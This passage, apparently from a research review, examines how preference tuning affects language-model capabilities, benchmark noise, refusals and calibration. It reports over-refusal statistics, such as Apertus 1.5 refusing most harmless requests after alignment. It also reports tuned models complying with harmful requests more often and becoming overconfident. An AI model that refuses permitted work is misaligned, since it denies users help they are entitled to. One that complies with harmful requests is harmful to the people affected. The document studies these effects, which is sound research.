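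Both standard errors above are too small if the questions come in groups. DROP, SQuAD and QuAC, on which InstructGPT's scores fell, ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping on DROP, using Anthropic's models, the standard error of a single score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If two models' scores each had an error that large and were compared without pairing, they would have to differ by about 3.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

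Small tests, such as HumanEval with its 164 programming problems, can miss large losses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level if only their overall scores are compared, and by about 8 points if they are compared problem by problem. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

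Averaging several answers per question reduces noise, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang found that this variation between attempts usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, sampling two answers per question reduces the variance by a third and sampling four halves it. Sampling more can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

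Training also adds randomness. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. On one question-answering test, these models differed significantly more often than chance would predict. So even a precise measurement of one tuned model may not predict well how a second run of the same recipe would score.

### Prompts and chat templates

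Adding questions to a test doesn't reduce the variance that comes from choosing a particular prompt, judge or temperature, as Messing (2026) showed in simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A very large test can therefore give a narrow error bar around a score that another reasonable prompt would have changed by several points.

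In an early example, Askell and colleagues' Lambada scores depended much more on the layout of the test than on the alignment prompt. The official version of the test is in lower case, with typing errors and stray spaces around punctuation. The researchers also tried a tidied version from OpenAI and a fill-in-the-blank version. When they added the alignment prompt, they also changed the framing, presenting the passage as the draft of a story that an assistant was showing to a user. Some of the small measured loss could come from this framing.

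Tuned models usually receive their input in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. Using the same prompt for both therefore gives one of them an unfamiliar format, the tuned model if the markers are left out and the base model if they are included. A model can also score lower with its own template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a lot.

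Including solved examples in the prompt can change whether a tuned model or its base model scores higher. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With solved examples, the instruction-tuned versions did better than their base models. Without them, the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 scored 32.7% and 31.2% lower than the base versions. The prompt may not explain all of this, because the researchers also used different methods to generate answers from the two kinds of model.

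Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples to show them the answer format, and tested the tuned models without any. This is reasonable, since a base model may not give a readable answer without examples, but it means the prompt changed along with the training. A better design tests both models with every prompt. To compare each model at its best, researchers should choose its prompt using a separate set of questions. Otherwise, the model tested with more prompts gets an unfair advantage.

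### Scoring and answer extraction

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When another language model judged Gemma 2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. Scoring by probabilities, which doesn't use any text the model writes, can therefore make a model appear to have lost a capability it still has. On MATH, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

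The prompt still somewhat affected what the models got right. When people checked samples of the answers from all six tests, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 prompts.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects from other changes that preserve a question's meaning. For each kind of change, they measured how far scores fell under the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. Rewording the question lowered the six open models' scores by only about a point or less, so the two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. If tuning changes how sensitive a model is to stray characters, that will look like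 a change in ability on a test that uses a single format.

A model can also appear to have lost knowledge when only its answer format has changed, because the program that extracts answers may miss the new format. In the study by Harmon and colleagues, some models trained on code answered with a number when the options were numbers, though the test required a letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues concluded that the measured forgetting in these models depended heavily on the extraction method. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) calls a similar effect "superficial forgetting". Its models were trained on GSM8K while they were made to unlearn other datasets, and they often stopped answering in multiple-choice form. The scoring rule marked every answer in another form wrong.

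Answer length causes similar problems. If tuning makes a model reason at greater length, it may reach the token limit before stating its answer. A model may also keep writing after its answer. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) deleted everything after the answer because Qwen models sometimes wrote nonsense after a finished solution. Harmon and colleagues had to stop base models from continuing into the next question.

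Refusals need to be counted separately. If a tuned model refuses 30 of 1,000 questions that it used to answer correctly, it loses 3 points of accuracy, which matters to users but doesn't show whether the model knows less. Leaving out the refused questions makes a model that refuses mostly hard ones look better than it is, so it makes sense to report accuracy both with and without them. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measure refusals, adherence to a required format and wordiness separately from accuracy. They test each model with three random seeds and report the average change relative to the starting model.

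### Temperature and leaked test questions

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this can also change the average score. Suppose that, across a set of true/false questions, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. At its normal temperature, it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the more likely answer, so it correctly answers every question where its chance was above one half, and scores 75%.

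Preference tuning makes answers less varied, so it can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. At a fixed temperature, the tuned model in this example could gain 8 points without learning anything. On questions where the base model was wrong more often than right, the same effect would lower the score even if the model had lost no knowledge. Testing both models at several temperatures, as Anthropic did for its largest code model, helps separate these effects from a change in knowledge.

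Test questions that leak into training data can distort the comparison in either direction. If the base model memorized some answers from the web, tuning may disrupt the memorized text without affecting the skill, so the score falls. If the questions were in the tuning data, the score rises and may hide a loss elsewhere. Newly written questions are the best protection. Rewording old questions also helps, because a model that has only memorized the text should do worse on them.

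### Comparing a model with its own past best

Some studies measure forgetting during training by comparing the current model with the best earlier checkpoint. Shen and colleagues do this for each problem. If $m(q,t)$ is the probability that the model solves problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, their "unrecovered loss" is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{s\le t} m(q,s)-m(q,t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over problems. Researchers can only estimate these probabilities from a limited number of answers, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a problem is 50% at each of ten checkpoints, and researchers estimate it from 160 answers each time. The estimates have a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 6 points above the truth. The model will seem to have lost 6 points when nothing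 has changed. More checkpoints make this bias worse.

Cross-fitting avoids the problem by choosing the best checkpoint with one set of answers and scoring it with another. Shen and colleagues randomly split the 160 answers from each checkpoint into two halves. They find the best checkpoint using one half and take its score from the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. They repeat this with 100 random splits. The chosen checkpoint is sometimes not really the best, so the method tends to understate the loss. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence that the model got worse at some problems.

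They also test whether a change on a single problem is larger than sampling alone would produce. Even with 160 answers at each checkpoint, the estimated solve rate for a problem that the model solves about half the time has to change by more than 11 percentage points to pass this test.

Shen and colleagues trained models with checkable rewards rather than human preferences, but the same bias affects any comparison with a past best. In one of their runs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 23.7% to 34.4% on competition mathematics, yet its unrecovered loss was 17.5 points. Each problem's best score can come from a different checkpoint, and no single checkpoint was ever 17.5 points better than the final model.

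### What a sound comparison must report

A simple way to measure noise is to compare a model with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two sets of answers from the same model should show no average difference, and any $F$ between them comes from sampling. Kaplan applied the test to traits such as compliance with harmful requests, but it works equally well for accuracy. It can still miss false changes caused by guessing. If the base model always guesses B on a question it doesn't know, and the tuned model always guesses C, neither would change its answer in a null test.

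Kaplan also asks researchers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. If 11% of answers to 1,000 questions go from right to wrong and another 11% go from wrong to right, the net change is zero, but the real loss could still be almost 3 points. A loss of ability could also depend on whether the model's reasoning is switched on, as the effect of harmful training data did in one of Kaplan's experiments. When Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, its answers barely shifted until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the shift grew steadily as the harmful share rose.

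At a minimum, a study that reports an alignment tax, or the lack of one, should give:

- the exact earlier checkpoint, and the number of training runs;
- the number of questions, both accuracies, $F$ and $BT$, with the chance correction and the ceiling for multiple-choice tests;
- a paired standard error that allows for grouped questions, and the largest loss the data can't rule out;
- the prompts, templates, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting for each model, with results from more than one prompt;
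- the method of extracting answers, and the number that were refusals, unreadable or cut off;
- any known overlap between the test and the training data;
- the result for a control model trained from the same checkpoint with equal compute.

A control is necessary because any further training can cause forgetting, with or without preference data. One option is to fine-tune the same checkpoint on the preferred answers alone. Another is to run DPO with randomly swapped labels, so that the model trains on the same text but learns nothing about what people prefer. If preference tuning lowers a score by 5 points and the control lowers it by 4, the preferences account for only about 1 point of the loss.

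Shen and colleagues ran a control of this kind to test whether the order of training data causes forgetting. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run, one in the original order and one in random order. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with random order. Without the random-order run, they might have attributed all 12.4 points to the order.

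An "equal compute" control for RLHF can match either total compute or the number of weight updates. The two differ because RLHF uses much of its compute to generate answers. A fine-tuned control with the same total compute would get many more updates, and might forget more for that reason alone. A control with the same number of updates would use less compute. A study should state which it matched, and preferably run both controls.

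## Which benchmarks show a loss and which miss it?

A model can keep its scores on the best-known benchmarks and still get much worse at something else. After training on legal data, a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. But its score on questions in languages other than English fell by 16.4%, a loss that a developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed. Thede and colleagues use this case to introduce *CapTrack*, but they don't specify whether the training was instruction tuning or DPO.

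### What CapTrack measures

*CapTrack*, published in March 2026, combines 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the abilities they test into three groups:

- what a model can do with a suitable prompt, such as recalling facts, solving problems, or working in another language;
- what it does by default, such as how often it refuses, how much an answer covers and how long it is;
- how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a required format, calling software tools, remembering earlier turns of a conversation and citing the right source.

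The researchers adapted some of the benchmarks. To test whether a model can keep to a strict format, they asked it to answer school mathematics problems in a fixed JSON layout. To see how it handles an incomplete request, they took long prompts and cut off the last 100 tokens, including the question at the end.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. For DPO, they trained each model on one pass through 126,000 preference pairs. About 40% of the pairs were on law or, in separate runs, on medicine. All results are changes relative to the starting model's score, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as −5%. A language model did the scoring for 14 of the 52 measures, and replacing it with other judges typically moved the results by about one percentage point.

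Changes in one ability poorly predicted changes in the others. The median absolute correlation across all pairs of abilities was 0.21, and only 5% of pairs were highly correlated. A steady MMLU-Pro score is therefore weak evidence that a model's tool use or Hindi is intact.

### What DPO changed

DPO did much less damage than instruction tuning in these experiments, but the damage was uneven. These are the results for the models trained on legal data:

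| Ability | Change after DPO |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, basic mathematics and code | Largely unchanged |
| Harder reasoning problems | Small losses, such as −1.2% for Llama |
| Answering from a supplied text | Small losses at most |
| Mathematics and reading in other languages | About −9%, with Gemma mostly unaffected |
| Refusing unsafe requests | −1.1% for Qwen, −7.1% for Llama |
| Length of answers | Down by up to 6.7% |
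| Using software tools | −5.3% for Qwen, mostly stable for the others |

The multilingual result is the clearest loss of ability in the table. It comes from 500 mathematics problems in ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili, and 500 reading questions in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi. For a model that started at 80% on one of these tests, a 9% drop would be about 7 points. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of about 5 points between two separate scores on 500 questions, so the drop is probably real. It also fits the InstructGPT results, where translation and reading declined most.

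The lower refusal score means the Llama models complied with harmful requests more often. This test has only 200 prompts, so a 7.1% drop amounts to at most 14 fewer refusals per model. For tool use, the losses appeared mainly on a harder benchmark that requires several steps, while scores on a simpler one fell less. A developer who used only the simpler benchmark could have missed the loss.

Thede and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward model on one mid-sized model from each family. Knowledge and default behaviour changed little, but the Llama model got noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. So the abilities most at risk depend on the training method as well as the model.

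The main limitation of *CapTrack* is that all seven models had already gone through their developers' own instruction and preference tuning, so it measures the effect of a second round. Abilities that a model lost in the first round are already missing from the baseline, and the first round may have taught some of what the model lost in the second, such as a readiness to refuse. The choice of law and medicine is less of a problem, since general training data gave neither consistently better nor worse results.

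Relative changes also make strong models look more stable than weak ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A 4-point fall would count as −10% from a score of 40%, but as −5% from a score of 80%.

### Losses in culture, gains in mathematics

Harmon and colleagues started from base models, so their study includes the first round of tuning. They split 12 benchmarks into almost 100 subjects, grouped these by topic, and computed the chance-corrected count of forgotten questions for each group. After instruction tuning, forgetting was low to moderate overall and highest in culture and factual knowledge. In mathematics, by contrast, many answers went from wrong to right.

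Training base models to reason at length gave a similar result. Forgetting was mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture, while mathematics and logic improved a lot. One exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a specialized mathematics model, which showed substantial forgetting in many subjects.

A plausible reason for this split is that a model can often work out a logic problem even if training has disturbed its usual way of solving it, but it can't work out who wrote a particular novel. Harmon and colleagues suggest that much of the gain comes from making better use of existing knowledge, because a base model often needs a carefully written prompt to use that knowledge. If so, mathematics scores may rise after tuning even if the model has learned no new mathematics.

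However, these results can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Harmon and colleagues compared the finished instruction-tuned releases of Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 with their base models. The developers had used both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and either could have caused the losses in culture and knowledge. Separating their effects requires scores from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and before preference tuning.

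### Scores before and after the preference stage

Some developers of open models now publish these scores. The most detailed are for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning, largely with checkable rewards. The table shows the change in points for each score from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint.

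| Test | Task | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey precise instructions | −2.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| IFBench | Obey less familiar instructions | −1.7 | −2.6 | +1.9 | +6.6 |
| Safety | Several safety tests combined | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −2.0 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
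| PopQA | Recall facts | +3.9 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | +2.8 | +1.9 | +7.9 | +6.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | +7.3 | +6.1 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | +2.7 | +4.0 | +10.4 | +20.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | +5.1 | +4.5 | +13.2 | +15.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests, judged by a language model | +6.7 | +9.5 | +21.5 | +27.5 |

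The full results contain 74 such differences across the four models. Only 13 are negative, and only seven are drops of more than one point.

This is weak evidence that tuning on human preferences is harmless, because the preference pairs did not come from human raters. For the Think models, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. The team chose this contrast to improve reasoning. The Instruct models trained on similar pairs and on others that GPT-4.1 judged. The team also did not test the tuned models on translation, questions in other languages or short answers about a passage, so its tests could not have detected most of the losses found in InstructGPT or the multilingual loss reported in *CapTrack*.

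The clearest drop is in precise instruction following, where both Think models got worse on both tests. The size of the drop is uncertain, because one of the paper's tables implies that the 32B model fell 3.3 points on IFEval and another implies 1.4. IFEval scores also vary more between runs than most benchmark scores do, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. But an earlier development version of the 7B model lost 4.5 points on IFEval, so the direction seems reliable.

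The pairs may explain this. Qwen3 32B scored 69 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on AIME 2024 but only 25 points higher on IFEval, the smallest gap among the ten tests that Ettinger and colleagues list. A rejected answer was therefore much more likely to contain bad mathematics than to break a rule about format, so DPO could learn less about format from the pairs. The explanation is imperfect, since the development model got about a point worse at BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, despite a gap of 49 points.

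On PopQA, which tests factual recall, all four Olmo 3 models scored about 4 points higher after DPO, then lost some or all of the gain in the reinforcement learning stage. Instruct 7B rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, then fell to 14.1%. If Olmo 3 is typical, the harm that tuning does to factual recall may not come from preference tuning. Part of the rise after DPO could come from the scoring, which marks a response correct if it contains the right answer, so a longer response that mentions several candidates has a better chance of passing.

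Other developers publish less detail. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an open model's scores on three tests before and after a stage called APO, probably short for anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO. Scores rose from 50.7% to 57.3% on MMLU-Pro, from 73.2% to 75.5% on MMLU-Redux, and from 53% to 70% on AIME 2026. These tests consist of exam questions and competition mathematics, where Olmo 3's scores also held steady or rose. They would not show a loss in translation or in refusals.

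Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions, did very well on standard tests but very badly on a less common one, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, found that it beat its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, and that the 8-billion-parameter version followed instructions better than every model they compared it with. But in the developers' test of harmless requests, that version refused 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages, according to figures quoted in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026). The 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came during DPO, even though the judge that ranked the model's newly sampled answers scored only helpfulness.

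Preference tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 9.1 points overall in a model whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining had ended with safety-related text.

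### Which tests fall, hold steady or rise

The evidence so far suggests a rough classification. The table covers changes during preference tuning only, not the whole path from the base model.

| Kind of test | Usual change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, and written answers about a passage | Falls | InstructGPT |
| Mathematics and reading in other languages | Falls | CapTrack, except in Gemma |
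| Refusing harmful requests | Often falls | CapTrack, *Similar Models Learn Differently* |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Can fall sharply | Apertus 1.5 |
| Obeying precise instructions | Falls in some models | Olmo 3 Think |
| Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common sense | Changes little | InstructGPT, Sparrow, CapTrack, Olmo 3 Think |
| Hard mathematics, programming and logic puzzles | Often rises | Olmo 3, EngGPT2 |
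| Open-ended requests scored by a judge | Rises | Olmo 3 |

Scores on translation and multilingual tests probably fall because preference data contains so few examples that use these skills. InstructGPT's data was almost entirely English, and only about 4,000 of the 200,000 prompts (2%) in Olmo 3 Think's preference data came from a multilingual collection. A model can also fail these tests in more ways than a multiple-choice test. For example, it may understand a question in Hindi but lose the point by answering in English.

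Refusals are sensitive for a different reason. Preference tuning is supposed to change them, and many requests are close to the line between acceptable and harmful, so a small shift in a model's threshold for refusing can change its response to a large share of borderline prompts. Tuning can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the training data. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, so a developer also needs a test of harmless ones.

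Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge change little because the tests require very little writing. The model only has to rank the correct option above three or so others, and it can keep that ranking even if its style and the exact probabilities have shifted a good deal. The knowledge comes from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and a short round of preference tuning creates little pressure to change it. In the Olmo team's tests, MMLU scores varied by only about 0.2 points between runs of the same model, so a large net loss would be visible.

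These tests do sometimes show a loss. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to teach models updated facts and then ran six common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The preference stage changed the average by +0.2 points for a Qwen 3 model, −1.3 for a Llama model and −2.1 for a small Gemma 4 model. The Gemma model's MMLU score fell from 52.8% to 49.8%. The baseline was a checkpoint that had already had further training on plain text. The released chat model scored only 29% under the same test conditions, which did not use its chat template, so the final model would have appeared to gain 21 points if that had been the baseline.

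Mathematics, programming and logic scores rise partly because the preferred answers tend to work through a problem in more detail. The gains in Olmo 3 are much larger for the Instruct models, which had no separate reasoning text and so benefited more from writing out their steps. A program can also check the answers to these tests, so developers can see immediately whether a set of preference pairs helps, and drop it if it doesn't. The Olmo team chose its training mixture this way.

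Preference tuning should raise a model's AlpacaEval score, so a rise is weak evidence of greater ability. A language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval, and a language model also judged many of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. Training a model on one judge's preferences usually raises the scores it gets from another.

Whether a benchmark shows a loss also depends on the amount of training. Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the model had seen about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, after which more data either did not help or lowered them. Its AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point, so a team that tracked only AIME would have kept training and missed the stall or decline on the other two.

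### When a test is too easy or too hard

A benchmark is saturated when models get nearly everything right. Saturation can hide a loss because a model may become considerably weaker and still answer easy questions correctly. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(a-d)$, where $a$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. If training lowers $a$ by 0.5, a score of 50% falls to 38%, but a score of 95% falls only to 92%.

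The refusal results in *Similar Models Learn Differently* may be an example of a benchmark missing a loss because its prompts are too easy. After the same DPO training, refusals fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, by 10.2 on BeaverTails and by 15.5 on the unsafe part of XSTest. AdvBench consists of blunt requests for help with obviously harmful acts, which most tuned models refuse easily. The unsafe prompts in XSTest closely resemble harmless ones, so they are closer to the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers. A developer who used only AdvBench would have concluded that DPO hardly affected refusals.

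Looking at the share of wrong answers can reveal a loss that seems minor in the overall score. Olmo 3 Think 7B fell from 94.4% to 92.4% on MATH after DPO, which means its errors rose by about a third, from 5.6% to 7.6%. MATH scores varied by only about 0.25 points between runs, so randomness in the model's sampling is an unlikely explanation. The same model gained 5 points on the harder AIME problems, and without MATH, the evaluation would have shown only gains in mathematics.

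Very hard tests can also miss a loss, because a model that starts near zero has little room to fall. In the example above, the same drop in ability would lower a score of 7% to about 4%. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 7.2% on AIME 2025 before DPO, so its score had far more room to rise than to fall. A loss is easiest to detect when the starting model answers roughly a third to four fifths of the questions correctly. For multiple choice, the lower limit should be higher to allow for guessing.

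Developers tend to choose tests to track progress rather than to detect losses. Ettinger and colleagues added harder benchmarks and removed saturated and noisy ones, which makes sense for that purpose. But a skill that every model mastered years ago may then go untested, and nobody will notice if a new training recipe damages it. Replacing an easy test of such a skill with a harder one would be better than leaving the skill untested.

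### Is a change of style a lost capability?

*CapTrack* counts it as forgetting when a model gives shorter answers or uses fewer bullet points, tables and emojis. Some of the largest drops it reports are of this kind. Instruction tuning on legal data cut the Gemma models' verbosity score by 39.3% and their formatting score by 46.5%. Many users, especially lawyers, would consider that an improvement. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be good or bad depending on the use, and note that models whose default behaviour changed a lot often kept their underlying abilities.

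There is still a case for measuring style, because most people use a model's default behaviour and never learn that a different prompt would have produced a fuller answer. Instruction tuning made Llama's answers cover 14.1% less of the relevant information, which is a loss for these users even if the model could still produce the missing information.

A change in behavior is best counted as a loss when the model no longer does what the user asked. A short answer is a loss if the user asked for a detailed explanation, but not if it correctly answers a simple question. Refusing a harmless request is also a loss, even if rewording the request would have worked. An average loss of capability should therefore include unnecessary refusals and ignored instructions, with verbosity and formatting reported in a separate column.

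Some lower scores can't be judged without reading the answers. On the prompts with the final question removed, instruction tuning lowered the Gemma models' score by 54.9% because they refused more often. A flat refusal is unhelpful there, but pointing out that the question is missing would be better than guessing.

Style also affects scores on tests meant to measure ability. Preference data tends to reward length, and in about a fifth of the pairs originally collected for Olmo 3 Instruct, the preferred answer was at least 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. To keep the model concise, the team removed conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on AIME and MATH than one trained without the limit, though in informal tests the team almost always preferred the more concise model's answers.

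On the benchmarks alone, the concise version would have appeared to have lost mathematical ability, but it became the better model after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that, at the 7B size, this happened because training limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could fit more useful reasoning within that limit.

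## Do calibration and variety of output suffer even when accuracy holds?

Even if a tuned model answers as many questions correctly as its base model, its confidence may no longer match how often it is right, and its answers to the same prompt may become nearly identical. These problems are related, because a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer is both very confident and very repetitive.

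### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

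Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 7.5 points.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in this example is right 67.5% of the time overall. If it reported 67.5% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects this. Lower is better, and the score is 0.219 if the model always reports 67.5% but 0.214 if it reports 75% for the first hundred answers and 60% for the second.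 AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it assigns to an answer's tokens, asking it for a number, or sampling many answers and counting how many agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

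### From GPT-4 to current models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* provides the best-known early evidence. OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the four options in MMLU questions with how often those options were right. The probabilities matched these frequencies closely in the base model and much less closely after post-training, although RLHF left the model's average score across a set of exams unchanged.

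Developers have mostly stopped publishing this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Evidence on whether the problem persists therefore comes mainly from open models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned releases on MMLU. The table shows the results in percent, with the chat template applied to the tuned models.

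| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

Accuracy rose in every model, but so did calibration error, which went from an average of 6.2 points to 22.0. The chat template accounts for 2.7 points of the increase. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was about as badly calibrated as a model with the same accuracy that was completely certain of every answer, which would have an error of 41.9 points. In each family, the larger model's error grew by at most about half as much as the smaller one's.

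These releases had been through every stage of post-training, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from preference tuning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested three models from one lineage: Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

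*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports similar results for Tülu 3 8B. Confident errors, as the paper defines them, rose from 258 after SFT to 621 after DPO. The model's probabilities also became more concentrated at each stage, including the final stage, which used checkable answers.

However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT can also damage calibration. The damage was smaller with label smoothing, which gives a little of the training target's probability to tokens other than the correct one.

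Overconfidence is common but not universal among finished commercial models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but an accuracy of about 82%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on questions without distracting material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

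Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. None of these three studies tested a base model, so they can't show what tuning changed. But the results for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 show that a tuned model need not be badly overconfident.

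### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Base models tend to be calibrated because their training penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its preferred answer to a group of similar questions and is right on 60% of them. Counting all other answers as one alternative, its average prediction loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, its loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes easy improvements like this one, provided the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Almost all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. When the same models reasoned step by step about school mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many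 of the sampled solutions ended in a different one.

Reward maximization has no such correction. On a group of questions where answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.6. One that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Maximizing reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty even if the grader never makes a mistake, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

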